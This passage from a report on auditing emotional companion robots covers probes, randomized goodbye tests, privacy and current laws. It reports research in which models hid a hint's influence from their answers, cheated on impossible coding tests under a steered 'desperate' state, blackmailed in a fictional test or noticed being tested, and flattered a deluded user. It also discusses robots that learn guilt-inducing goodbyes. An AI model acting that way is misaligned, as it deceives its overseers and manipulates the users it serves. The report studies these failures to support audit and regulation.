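Telling users that the robot is a machine is the easiest of these measures, though laboratory experiments give little reason to think it protects people well. Researchers often leave it out of the robot's instructions. In *Why did My Robot Just Change Personality?*, Ashok, Babel and colleagues (2026) reviewed ten studies of robots that run on language models and examined the prompts, the written instructions that set up each robot's character. Nine of the ten prompts gave the robot an identity, but none had it tell users about the language model or set out the limits of its body and sensors. The experimenters may have told participants some other way.

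A published objective would reveal much more about a maker's incentives, but it can look harmless and still have bad effects. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) includes its instructions for making replies warmer, which were to add empathy, reassurance and an informal style without changing any facts. Few people would object to these instructions, yet the models became less reliable and more sycophantic (inclined to tell users what they want to hear). A published objective would also leave out any rule that a programmer wrote by hand. Babel and colleagues describe a proposal by Tarsney to disclose model versions, prompts and unedited outputs, which would expose an instruction to look sad when the user leaves if it was in the prompt.

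### Asking the robot why it looked sad

In a robot built like Emo-H2A, separate software reads the emotion from the language model's hidden states and moves the face. The model has no record of what the face did unless that software also adds a note to the conversation. Without that note, if an owner asks the robot to explain an expression, the model can only produce a plausible guess. The answer will still be fluent, because the model composes explanations the same way it composes everything else.

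Researchers test whether a model states the real reasons for its answers by adding a misleading hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and checking whether the model mentions the hint after following it. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, analysed 12 models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The models chose the wrong answer suggested by the hint in 10,506 cases. They mentioned the hint in both their reasoning and their answer in 32.4% of these cases, only in their reasoning in 55.4%, and in neither in 11.8%.

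Young searched for keywords, which can miss a paraphrase, and a model would sometimes have picked the same wrong answer without a hint. But these limitations don't easily explain some of the gaps between reasoning and answers. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93% of its reasoning traces and in none of its answers. A robot's owner normally hears only the answer, so a maker that stores the reasoning could see influences that the owner can't. Even the maker would miss some of them. *Thought Branches* (2025) suggests that a hint may act as a slight bias that builds up without being mentioned in the reasoning. The study tests for this by restarting the reasoning from different points and comparing where it leads.

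A false explanation can also be worse than none. Babel and colleagues cite work by Danry and co-authors in which deceptive AI-written explanations could persuade people more than honest ones. A robot that says "I looked sad because I care about you" might keep its owner at home longer than one that only looks sad.

Models do badly on questions about emotional states too. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) added a direction associated with pain to the hidden states of three language models while they worked on neutral tasks, then asked them whether anything had changed. The largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, never named the pain in 2,880 trials, but the direction did affect its behaviour. When it had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials with the pain direction, compared with 16% to 29% with a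 sadness direction.

A simple classifier distinguished pain from sadness in the models' hidden states with 98% to 100% accuracy. With extra training, the two smaller models learned to report the pain correctly on every new task, so a maker could perhaps train a robot to report its states. But this skill carried over poorly to states that weren't in the training. Ferrara also gave the altered answers to a model with nothing added to its hidden states, and that model recognised the emotion in them. An outsider may therefore learn more by studying what a robot says than by asking it how it feels.

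Asking a model about its state can also change that state. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) had eight models rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were from 0 to 9 during ordinary conversations, and compared the ratings with readings of the models' hidden states. Where ratings and earlier readings were positively related at all, the readings explained only about 2% of the variation in the ratings. The question typically shifted the readings by 3.1 standard deviations, and a question about the length of the last reply shifted them just as much.

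These experiments used fairly small models, and an artificial push to the hidden states may differ from anything that happens in normal use. But the results don't support the idea that an owner can detect manipulation by interviewing the robot.

### Reading the model's internal states

The classifier that separated pain from sadness is a probe, a small program that estimates one property from a larger model's hidden states. To build one for sadness, engineers run the model on texts whose emotion they already know, record the hidden states, and find the combination of numbers that best separates the sad texts from the others. They then test the probe on new texts. High accuracy shows only that the hidden states contain information about sadness. To find out whether the model uses that information, engineers shift the hidden states in the direction the probe identified and check whether the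 output changes.

Persona vectors apply this approach to character traits. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. Software then finds a direction by subtracting averages, much as Emo-H2A does for pleasant and unpleasant words, but it compares whole replies that display the trait with replies that display its opposite. Developers can monitor how far the model moves in that direction, or push it the other way if further training has introduced something unwanted. A robot maker could describe the trait as "makes people feel guilty about leaving" and record how far the model moves toward it at every goodbye.

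*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), published by Claude's developer, Anthropic, is the most detailed work on emotions. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions and calculated a vector for each emotion from the model's hidden states. The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user wrote cheerfully about having taken a painkiller, the "terrified" vector was more active if the dose was dangerous than if it was safe. The vectors' activity just before Claude began a reply predicted the reply's emotional tone, with a correlation of 0.87. In a robot, such a reading could be available before the robot's face moved.

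The "loving" vector is the most relevant to a companion robot. One test message came from a user who believed their paintings predicted disasters. Claude normally suggested coincidence and proposed a way to check. When Sofroniew and colleagues added the "loving" vector, Claude told the user they might have extraordinary intuition and shouldn't fear their gift. The vector made the model both warmer and less honest, which is bad for someone who lives alone with it.

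Another of their experiments shows why reading transcripts isn't enough. Claude had to solve programming problems whose tests no honest solution could pass. It cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers strongly suppressed the "desperate" vector and about 70% of the time when they strongly increased it. In one transcript with the increased vector, Claude cheated without using any emotional language, so a reader could not have told that an emotion vector had contributed.

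The same team failed to find a lasting mood. They trained a probe on scripted dialogues in which a character had an emotion but didn't always express it. The probe identified the correct emotion out of 15 in 71% to 83% of cases for four of the five types of dialogue, and in 39% for the fifth. But on ordinary documents, it responded most to passages with hardly any emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the scripts. An auditor could not rely on such a probe to tell whether a robot's sadness is part of a longer mood or appears only when its owner is about to leave.

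*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) also objects that a model can represent fear that belongs to the user or to a character in a story, and that simple probes may miss patterns that are spread across a network or depend on context. For example, a robot reading a sad novel aloud could trigger a sadness probe. However, Sofroniew and colleagues found separate representations for the emotions of the person speaking and those of the other person in the conversation. An auditor might be able to use the representation of the other person's emotions to read a robot's estimate of its owner's mood while the robot is talking.

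None of these readings identifies a purpose, because a high "loving" score when the user leaves could come from training that rewarded minutes of use or from training on old novels. Comparing the model before and after training would be more informative. Sofroniew and colleagues did this for the training that turned the basic language model into an assistant, and found that vectors such as "brooding" and "gloomy" became more active while "playful" and "exuberant" became less active. A robot maker could run the same set of farewells through its model before and after training on customer data. If the guilt reading rose only at farewells, the training would be the most likely cause.

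Emo-H2A already takes readings of this kind on a physical robot, but uses them to animate the face, not for auditing. Outsiders would need the maker's help to take such readings from a sealed product. A probe on the language model would also miss expressions generated by a separate network, such as the one that predicts smiles for Columbia's Emo.

### A dashboard for the owner

Probes can also serve ordinary users. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built a panel that sits beside a text chatbot and shows what the model has inferred about the user. They trained probes for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status on conversations in which language models played different kinds of user. The software adds an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and reads the model's hidden state at its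 end. The panel shows the most likely category with a confidence percentage, and the user can overrule it.

Nineteen people tried the panel while asking for advice on clothes, travel and exercise. After six messages, its readings were right 78% of the time on average. Across all messages, they were less accurate for women (58.6%) than for men (70.4%). The inferences also changed the advice. The chatbot had offered direct flights to Hawaii, but once the researchers set the user's status to low, it claimed there weren't any. One participant who made the same change while planning a ten-day trip to the Maldives got an eight-day itinerary.

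A companion robot could have a similar display on the owner's phone, with an entry such as "seems lonely, 70%". If the owner switched the entry off and the robot's goodbyes became more cheerful, the owner would learn that the robot had been adjusting them to its reading of loneliness, which a general notice would not reveal. But mood is harder to infer than age because it changes by the minute, and there may be no agreed answer to compare the reading with. Chen and colleagues leave open what a dashboard for voice or video would look like.

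Showing users what a robot has inferred about them could also backfire. Five participants felt uncomfortable seeing what the chatbot had inferred, and a person who reads that they seem lonely may feel lonelier. Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to how accurate its picture of them was. A robot that correctly identifies its owner's loneliness might therefore earn more trust while using the same inference to keep the owner at home.

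### Changing only the user's mood

A paired test examines how a robot responds to a person's mood without inspecting its internal workings. Testers prepare two versions of a scene in which an actor says "I'm off out now", once cheerfully and once miserably, with the same clothes, lighting and time of day. They play each version to the robot many times, because its responses vary, and compare its expressions. If the robot looks sad in 5% of cheerful goodbyes and 15% of miserable ones, testers need about 140 runs of each version to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

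A difference would not prove manipulation, since a good companion should respond differently to someone who is miserable. Testers could separate sympathy from targeting by adding scenes in which nobody is leaving. A robot that looks sad whenever the actor sounds miserable is probably mirroring them, but mirroring doesn't explain why a robot would look sad mainly when a miserable person starts to leave.

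Hundreds of recordings take a long time to watch, so testers may want software to judge them. Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026), in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, tested models that accept sound on a related task. They used synthetic speech to produce the same sentence in two tones of voice, and wrote a suitable reply for each. Each model was given one recording and both replies, and had to choose the reply that fitted the speaker's tone. Guessing would be right half the time. The best of the 11 models, Gemini 3 Pro, was right 55% of the time, or 65% when the instructions told it to pay attention to emotion.

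Gemini 3 Pro did far better when it received both recordings together and had to match them to the replies, scoring 84% without the extra instruction and 91% with it. Most models from other companies stayed near chance even then. Miller and colleagues also found that a model could recognise the emotion, choose the right reply when told the emotion in writing, and still fail when it had to do both from the recording. Human listeners scored between 62% and 100% on the same task. An audit that sent single clips to an automatic judge could clear a robot because the judge had ignored the tone of voice. Newer models may be better, but testers should check the judge on known examples before trusting it, and give it both recordings at once.

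In a short scene, the robot also has no history with the person. If it has learned over months that guilt works on a particular owner, an actor it has never met won't trigger the same response. Testers would need the maker to load an invented history into its memory, with a different mood in each copy.

The robot might also behave differently when it is being tested. Sofroniew and colleagues had this problem when they studied whether Claude would blackmail someone in a fictional company. They used an earlier version of the model because the finished one detected the test so readily that it never resorted to blackmail. A test in which an actor leaves the room 140 times in an afternoon would be at least as easy to detect.

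### Logging goodbyes and switching the expression off

Records from real homes avoid both problems. For every goodbye, the robot would store the mood it inferred, the expression its software chose, the expression it displayed and how long the owner stayed. The records would also need to include any wish the owner had stated about going out, and a measure of mood that doesn't come from the robot, such as an occasional question on the owner's phone. Without that separate measure, an audit would rely on the robot's emotion recognition to decide whether the robot had done harm.

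*Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories* (2025) estimates a user's emotional state at every turn of a text conversation and uses the sequence to judge how well a language model provides emotional support. The method tries to correct for the effect of the conversation so far on both the user's earlier and later moods. A similar log from a robot could reveal the opposite of support if owners' moods regularly fell when they tried to leave.

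A log alone can't establish whether a robot's sad face makes people stay longer, because the robot may look sad more often around lonely people, who linger anyway. To test this, the software can let the robot choose its expression as usual, then randomly either display it or substitute another. Because chance decides which is shown, lonely owners are equally likely to be in either group, so any reliable difference in how long people stay comes from the expression.

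A substitute for the sad face is hard to choose, because a face that suddenly goes blank could upset people more. A mild, friendly goodbye that is the same for everyone would be a more sensible baseline. Some owners might miss the robot's usual expression, but that is a small drawback compared with what researchers could learn from the test.

Researchers have already used switched-off comparisons with Paro, NAO and Pepper, but the robots in those studies followed scripts or fixed rules. The same design would reveal more with a robot that learns from its owners, because it would measure the effect of whatever the robot had learned without anyone needing to understand its network.

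### How many goodbyes a test needs

Chance differences between groups can hide a small effect, so an audit needs enough goodbyes to see past them. By convention, researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (the power of the test) and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect (the significance level). For two equal groups, the number needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

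where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. Because d is squared, an effect half as large needs four times as many goodbyes.

The table shows how large a test would need to be to detect three effects, assuming that the time people stay after saying goodbye has a standard deviation of five minutes and that each robot has one goodbye a day. An effect of 0.06 standard deviations is about how much people's emotional state improved from six weeks without Facebook, and 0.02 is the largest effect in Facebook's experiment on mood.

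| Effect size (d) | Extra time stayed | Goodbyes needed per group | Time for one owner | Time for 10,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60 seconds | about 390 | about 2 years | under a day |
| 0.06 | 18 seconds | about 4,360 | about 24 years | under a day |
| 0.02 | 6 seconds | about 39,000 | about 215 years | about 8 days |

An owner who suspected that the robot was delaying them by a few seconds could never confirm it from their own experience. A maker with 10,000 robots could confirm it within about a week, and could then either remove the expression causing the delay or make it more effective. This is a strong reason to give someone other than the maker access to the figures.

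The calculation treats every goodbye as a separate piece of evidence. That is reasonable for an immediate effect such as staying longer, because each goodbye is randomized separately. It doesn't work for lasting effects such as loneliness, because an owner cannot be in both groups for a year. Researchers would have to assign whole households and count each owner once. With 10,000 owners split evenly, they could detect an effect of about 0.06. With 2,000, the most that UBTECH expects to deliver this year, the smallest detectable effect would be about 0.13, which is larger than many of the lasting effects that researchers have found for feeds and chatbots. Even a maker that wanted to know whether its robots make people lonelier might therefore be unable to find out currently.

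### Harm to a few owners

A large sample doesn't help if the audit looks only at the average. In the invented goodbye example, a sad face made lonely owners stay five minutes longer and other owners leave 0.2 minutes sooner. If a robot shows everyone the sad face, these changes cancel out when about 3.8% of its owners are lonely. An auditor with data on a million goodbyes would correctly report no average effect, but would miss the five minutes added to every lonely owner's goodbye.

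A robot that reads moods is harder to catch this way because it targets only a few users. If 2% of owners are lonely and only they see the sad face, which makes them stay five minutes longer, the average stay rises by 0.1 minutes. With a standard deviation of five minutes, that is an effect of 0.02 standard deviations, and the audit would need about 78,000 goodbyes in total to detect it. Among the lonely owners, the effect is one standard deviation, so 16 goodbyes per group are enough. If lonely owners account for 2% of all goodbyes, the auditor would need about 1,600 goodbyes to collect those 32.

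The auditor can do this without knowing who is lonely. The log already records which goodbyes the robot picked for a sad face, and the coin flip within those goodbyes lets the auditor compare similar cases. This is better than dividing owners by age or a loneliness questionnaire, because a learned system may target people by a clue nobody thought to check, like the favourite colours in the simulation by Williams and colleagues.

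The more subgroups auditors compare, the more likely they are to find an effect that is only chance. If each comparison has a 5% risk of such a false alarm, 20 comparisons will produce one on average. Auditors should therefore choose the main comparisons beforehand and test any surprising result again on new data.

Individual owners may also be able to detect large effects on themselves. If the sad face delays a particular owner by five minutes, about a month of goodbyes would usually be enough to show it, provided the robot had a setting that turned the expression on and off at random and recorded the results. A maker could add such a setting cheaply. It would not detect effects of a few seconds, but the people who most need protection are those on whom the effect is large.

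### What the logs would cost in privacy

A log detailed enough to detect manipulation would reveal intimate details of the owner's life. It would contain the owner's mood several times a day, the hours when the home is empty and the effect of each attempt to comfort or delay the owner. A burglar, an insurer or a former partner could exploit this information. The log would also include visitors who had not agreed to be recorded. Seven of the 19 people who tried the dashboard by Chen and colleagues worried about privacy, some specifically about targeted advertising, even though the dashboard showed only four broad characteristics and no moods.

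The log also contains the data a maker would need to train a more manipulative robot, since it shows which expressions kept which kinds of people at home. A rule requiring every company to collect this data could leave owners worse off if companies were free to train on it.

One reply is that a robot that reads moods and remembers its owner, as UBTECH says the U1 does, already collects most of what an audit log would record. The log would add the coin flip and the expression displayed to information the company may already hold. This reply works well for the U1 but poorly for a simpler robot that stores nothing.

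Makers can also reduce the data that leaves the home. The robot needs to store only a mood label, an expression and a duration in minutes, and can delete the video. It could do the comparison itself and send only totals to the auditor, with a little random noise added so that nobody can work out one household's contribution. The noise barely affects a total from 10,000 owners but can swamp one from the few dozen who are lonely, where precision matters most. Somebody would also have to check that the robot's software reports the true totals.

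Regulators could avoid collecting data from everyone by using a panel of paid volunteers. Several hundred owners could agree to detailed logging for a few months, while an independent body held the data and no one was allowed to train on it. In the invented example, 1,600 goodbyes were enough to expose targeting of one owner in 50, and 400 volunteers would produce that many in four days. The panel would have to include lonely people, who may be less likely to sign up. The maker must not know which robots are in the panel, because it could make them behave better than the rest.

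## What laws and draft rules require makers to disclose and avoid

Makers have little reason to let outsiders test how their robots say goodbye unless a law requires it. China has gone furthest in writing rules for these machines. Its three documents differ greatly in legal force: a regulation that took effect in July 2026, ethics guidelines from November, and a December plan to draft a mandatory standard. The European Union, California and New York also have laws that cover some companion robots, although legislators wrote them mainly with software in mind.

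### China's regulation on human-like services

Five Chinese agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services in April 2026, and the measures took effect on 15 July. They cover AI services that simulate a person's personality, way of thinking and communication style to offer the public ongoing emotional interaction. Customer service bots, work assistants and teaching tools are exempt unless they offer such interaction.

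The definition depends on what a service does, so a robot can fall under it as easily as an app. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a guide from the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists text, images, audio, video or other formats as ways the service may reach users, and those other formats could include a robot's face or touch. 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) warn that a care robot with a lifelike face can come under several sets of rules at once, in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun. The UWORLD U1 is almost certainly covered, because it converses, remembers and reads moods. Paro, a robot seal, probably isn't, because it doesn't simulate a human personality.

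The Measures prohibit providers from using emotional manipulation to induce users to make unreasonable decisions that harm their rights and interests. Paying for an upgrade because the robot begged for it might count as such a decision, but staying at home for another ten minutes almost certainly would not.

They also prohibit inducing emotional dependence, but it is unclear whether a violation requires damage to the user's real relationships as well. Latham & Watkins translate the rule as a ban on excessively catering to users, inducing dependence or addiction, "and damaging" their real relationships. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) has "or" in the same place, and the Chinese wording that 段 and colleagues give has only a comma. If such damage is required, a regulator would have to show that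 the robot made its owner see less of other people, which researchers have struggled to establish even in controlled trials.

Another rule requires the provider to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, for instance by pressing a button or giving a voice command, and bars it from obstructing the exit by continuing the interaction. An app that replies "No, you're not going" plainly breaks this rule. It is less clear whether the rule covers a robot that frowns when its owner picks up a coat. The owner wants to leave the house but has not told the robot to stop, and a silent frown may not count as continuing the interaction.

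Providers must also tell users that they are dealing with AI, not a person. According to Latham & Watkins, if a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must repeat this in a pop-up and remind the user how long they have spent after every two hours of continuous use. That timing suits apps better than robots such as ElliQ. People use ElliQ in short bursts, so someone could be deeply attached to it without ever triggering the two-hour reminder.

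The strictest rules protect minors. Providers may not offer them virtual relatives or partners, and need a guardian's consent before offering children under 14 any other service of this kind. Providers must also give minors a separate mode with time limits, and let parents block particular characters and see summaries of their child's use. These rules could cause trouble for UBTECH's donation programme, because a donated robot that spoke to a child in an absent mother's voice would look very much like a virtual relative.

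A less prominent provision may do more to keep robots from learning to manipulate users. It requires providers to get separate consent before they train a model on sensitive personal information from users' interactions. The draft required consent for training on any interaction data. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, predicted that officials might soften or remove that requirement, and the final version is narrower. Moods that a robot reads from its owner's face may well count as sensitive, in which case the maker would need consent before using them to train goodbyes that keep the owner from leaving. How long the owner stayed is less likely to count, so a maker could perhaps train on that without asking.

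Officials handle enforcement. Before launching a service, a provider must assess its safety and send a report to the provincial internet regulator, which reviews these reports every year and can inspect providers that fail to do the assessment. The report must cover training data, how long people use the service and how the provider handles complaints. Latham & Watkins' list of required topics does not include what behavior the training rewards, which a regulator would most need to know about the sad goodbye.

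If a provider refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious, the fine is 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. It can reach 200,000 yuan if the violation endangers someone's life or health and causes harm. The usual maximum of 100,000 yuan is less than the price of the cheapest U1. The authorities can also order a company to stop providing the service, which would hurt a robot maker far more than a fine.

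### Guidelines against training for attachment

On 30 November 2026, China's science ministry published ethics guidelines for the research and development of intelligent robots. Developers of robots that offer emotional interaction or long-term companionship must not optimise them for longer use or stronger attachment, according to Global Times and the Xinhua report *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发* (温, 2026). They should also assess the risks of attachment, dependence and difficulty leaving, and give users a way to end both a conversation and the relationship.

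This provision best fits a sad goodbye that the robot learned in training. An inspector could check compliance by reading the training objective, without proving harm.

A company could still follow the wording and produce a clingy robot. If it rewarded high ratings for single conversations, the training objective would include neither time nor attachment. But Kirk and colleagues' experiment suggests that this kind of training selects for warmth that people later find harder to give up. The scripted version of the goodbye may also fall outside the wording, because writing a script involves no optimisation. Developers must also guard against emotional manipulation, but according to published accounts, this duty applies to robots for vulnerable groups such as children, older people and disabled people, which might not include a lonely 40-year-old owner.

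The guidelines are probably not binding, although news reports describe their contents as requirements. Neither Xinhua nor Global Times mentions a penalty for ignoring them. The same committee also drew up guidelines on brain-computer interfaces, which the ministry published as a reference for institutions and researchers (科学技术部's *《脑机接口研究伦理指引》和《人—非人动物嵌合体研究伦理指引》发布* (2024)), and the new ones may well have the same status.

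The guidelines could gain some force through ethics reviews, which other Chinese rules from spring 2026 require for AI work that poses ethical risks. Systems that strongly affect people's behaviour or emotions need a further review by experts, and 段 and colleagues think companion robots may fall into this category. Reviewers could use the guidelines as a checklist and ask the maker what behaviour the robot's training rewards. The guidelines also call for a new risk assessment after major technical updates, according to IT之家's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发，明确以人为本等 5 项基本原则*. This matters because a robot might start to discourage its owner from leaving only after an update. However, a company can skip the expert review if it already has another approval that takes ethics into account.

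### A standard that nobody has drafted yet

On 2 December, China's industry ministry announced a plan to draft a mandatory national standard on the ethical design of humanoid robots. From 3 to 9 December, it asked for comments on whether to start the project, according to unwire.hk's *中國擬訂人形機械人倫理標準 限制過度情感陪伴* (2026). Some press reports describe the project as further along than this. Langley, in *China plans rules to stop people falling for robots*, writes of draft rules, and Eastern Eye (2026) of draft standards. Drafting should take 18 months, according to ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026), so a finished text may not appear until mid-2028. Three robot makers, UBTECH, Unitree and AgiBot, are taking part.

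*我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, a Xinhua report by 周 and 张, lists the planned contents of a Chinese standard on the ethical design of humanoid robots. The standard would require a robot to keep reminding people that it is a robot for as long as it is switched on, to have a one-touch control that turns off its emotional mode, and to get the user's confirmation before intimate physical contact. It would also limit "excessive emotional companionship" and prohibit robots from inducing emotional dependence.

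News reports differ on how often robots would have to identify themselves. Eastern Eye reports that they would do so each time they are switched on and periodically after that, while Global Times (2026) has them doing so the whole time they are on. Xinhua's Chinese wording supports Global Times, but the drafters could still decide that a small light or a badge is enough.

The one-touch control could be the most useful part, because comparing the robot's behaviour with the mode on and off would give a rough baseline for its expressions. But if the control stopped the sad expressions while the robot still read users' moods and adjusted its words to them, the comparison would miss that part of its influence. The standard would apply only to humanoids, so it would not cover Paro, ElliQ or robot pets.

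### The EU bans manipulation that causes significant harm

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if three conditions are met. The technique must be intended to distort someone's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. It must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

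The ban requires only an effect, so it could apply to the learned goodbye even though no engineer planned the sad face. In its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission recognises that a system can learn manipulative techniques from training data or human feedback without anyone intending it. The harm requirement is a bigger obstacle, since losing ten minutes is not significant harm. The Act's preamble mentions harms that accumulate over time, so a case might succeed if an owner gradually gave up their friends and became seriously depressed, but someone would have to show that the robot was responsible.

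Article 5 also bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, but only if they cause significant harm or are likely to. One of the Commission's examples is an AI toy that rewards children with virtual praise for attempting increasingly risky challenges. The Act doesn't list loneliness as a vulnerability, so it protects a lonely 85-year-old, who may be covered because of age, more clearly than a lonely 40-year-old.

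The Act bans emotion recognition only in workplaces and education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. A robot may therefore read its owner's mood at home. In a care home it could read the residents' moods, but its maker would have to be careful if it also read the faces of staff, who are at work. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or voice, so software that looks for emotion only in transcribed words, as in NAO's interviews with students, would probably fall outside the definition.

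Emotion recognition that the Act permits still counts as high-risk. The resulting duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027. Makers will then have to build in automatic logging and keep technical documentation that includes what the system is designed to optimise for. Authorities can request both the logs and the documentation. These duties come closer than any other EU rule to revealing that a system is rewarded for minutes of use, although the maker could argue that the network controlling the face is a separate system from the one that reads moods. Systems already on the market by that date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly.

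Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Makers must ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Whoever deploys an emotion recognition system must also tell the people exposed to it that it is operating. This duty is more useful for companion robots, because owners know they bought a machine but may not know that it reads their mood. But the Act does not count someone who uses a system privately as a deployer. A care home would have to inform its residents. In a private home, the duty would apply only if the maker counted as the deployer, perhaps because it runs the robot's software on its own servers.

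National authorities can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of Article 5, and up to €15 million or 3% for breaches of Article 50. Owners can complain to these authorities, but the Act gives them no right to damages. Data protection law offers another route, and Italy's regulator has already fined Replika's maker €5 million, as 段 and colleagues report. They also write that some members of the European Parliament want to classify AI companions as high-risk.

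The EU's general consumer law has a lower threshold, because it prohibits unfair practices that distort consumers' economic decisions even if they cause no significant harm. The Commission counts continuing to scroll through a feed as such a decision. Staying with a robot for longer might also count, especially if the robot sells subscriptions. The Commission also plans to propose a Digital Fairness Act against manipulative and addictive design at the end of 2026. The Parliament and member states would then have to agree on a text, so the act doesn't protect people who buy a robot now.

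### California and New York

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers AI systems with a natural-language interface that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. The definition doesn't exclude robots. The law exempts voice-controlled speakers only if they neither sustain a relationship nor produce output likely to elicit an emotional response. It would cover a U1 sold in California but not Paro, which can't talk.

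The law requires little from makers of robots for adults. They must disclose that a companion is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise mistake it for a human, and current robots are too stiff to fool most people for long. They must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. When makers know a user is a minor, they must disclose that the user is talking to AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take measures against sexually explicit material.

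California's law does not prohibit a chatbot from acting sad when a user says goodbye. An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps to keep chatbots from encouraging more engagement, but legislators removed that provision before passing the bill. The provision would have given California a rule similar to the one in China's November guidelines, and users could have enforced it in court.

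New York's law, in force since November 2025, covers AI companions that remember earlier interactions, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. ElliQ, a robot that starts conversations by itself and that the state's Office for the Aging gives to older people, probably meets this definition. The provider must tell users, verbally or in writing, that they are not communicating with a human. This notice is required at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The provider must also have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Like California's law, New York's does not ban emotional manipulation.

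In New York, only the attorney general can bring a case, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. In California, a person injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Singer and Sheehan contrast this reliance on lawsuits with China's reliance on officials and detailed technical requirements, and note that neither approach has a track record at scale. Californians can sue only over a breach of the duties in the law itself, and a maker does not breach them if its robot gives the required notices and then looks heartbroken at the door.

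A product defect claim might work better. 段 and colleagues describe a Florida case against Character.AI in which the court refused to dismiss such a claim at an early stage because the claim concerned the app's design, not the ideas the app expressed. The case settled before the argument reached a jury. Such lawsuits matter for robots because American courts can order a company to hand over internal documents, which may include its training objective. An owner would first need an injury serious enough to justify the expense of suing, which ten minutes at the door would not be.

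California's law applies to a talking AI toy if it can sustain a relationship. A company that markets such a toy to children would struggle to argue that it didn't know its users were minors. A federal privacy law requires companies to get parents' consent before collecting personal information online, including voice recordings, from children under 13. Federal toy safety standards deal mainly with physical and chemical hazards. A toy could comply with both laws and the standards and still make a child feel guilty about going to bed.

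The table applies each set of rules to a robot that reads moods, uses a language model, and is sold to an adult. The robot has learned to look sad because this makes its owner stay longer.

| Rules | What the maker must tell the owner | Whether they ban the learned goodbye | Who could establish a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, Interim Measures | That it is AI, with extra reminders if the owner seems dependent | Possibly, as inducing dependence | Regulators |
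| China, November guidelines | That it is a robot | Yes, if longer use was a training goal, but they are probably not binding | Ethics reviewers who see the training objective |
| China, planned standard | That it is a robot, for as long as it is on | Probably, if the final text keeps the ban on inducing dependence | Depends on the final text |
| EU AI Act | That it is AI, unless obvious; that it reads emotions, if the maker is the deployer | Only if it causes significant harm or is likely to | National authorities, with better access to documents for new models from December 2027 |
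| California, SB 243 | That it is artificial, if people could mistake it for a human | No | Injured users, but only for breaches of the law's own duties |
| New York | That it is not human, at the start and every three hours | No | The attorney general, but only for breaches of the law's own duties |

### Whether the terms are too vague

Critics can fairly say that companies cannot comply with a rule against "excessive" companionship or "emotional manipulation" if nobody has defined those terms. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, argue that even the final version of the Interim Measures defines its concepts poorly and leaves it unclear which companies it regulates. They want the rules to separate the duties of direct and indirect providers. This would help when one company makes the body and another supplies the language model, since either could have caused a robot's sad goodbye.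 They also criticise the Measures' crude way of identifying vulnerable people and propose considering users' mental state, which would cover lonely adults whom age-based rules overlook.

Part of the vagueness is deliberate. Singer and Sheehan explain that Chinese regulators often write general rules and leave the definitions to technical standards, which experts can revise more easily. A precise definition can also leave out cases it should cover. While the Measures were still a draft, Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps write such standards, proposed that a system should count as engaging in emotional interaction if it meets at least two of three criteria: it has emotion recognition switched on, the results affect what it says, and it shows a "structured empathetic style".

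The U1 would meet at least the first two if it works as UBTECH describes. But a robot that can't read moods and looks sad at every goodbye would meet one at most, so it would escape the rules. In the invented goodbye example, such a robot kept lonely owners for five extra minutes. A test designed to catch sophisticated systems could therefore miss cruder ones that have the same effect on the people most at risk.

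The November guidelines avoid much of this difficulty because they regulate the training goal. "Longer use" is far easier to define than "manipulation", and a company knows whether its training rewards longer use. But in *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (Legal Affairs Reference, 2026), the governance researcher Xin Yanyan says that such principles still need to be translated into code that people can execute and audit. For companion robots, that could mean a standard format in which makers declare every quantity their training rewards, including ratings and subscription renewals, so that a company could not disguise a reward for attachment by calling it something else.

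### Whether reminders tell people anything new

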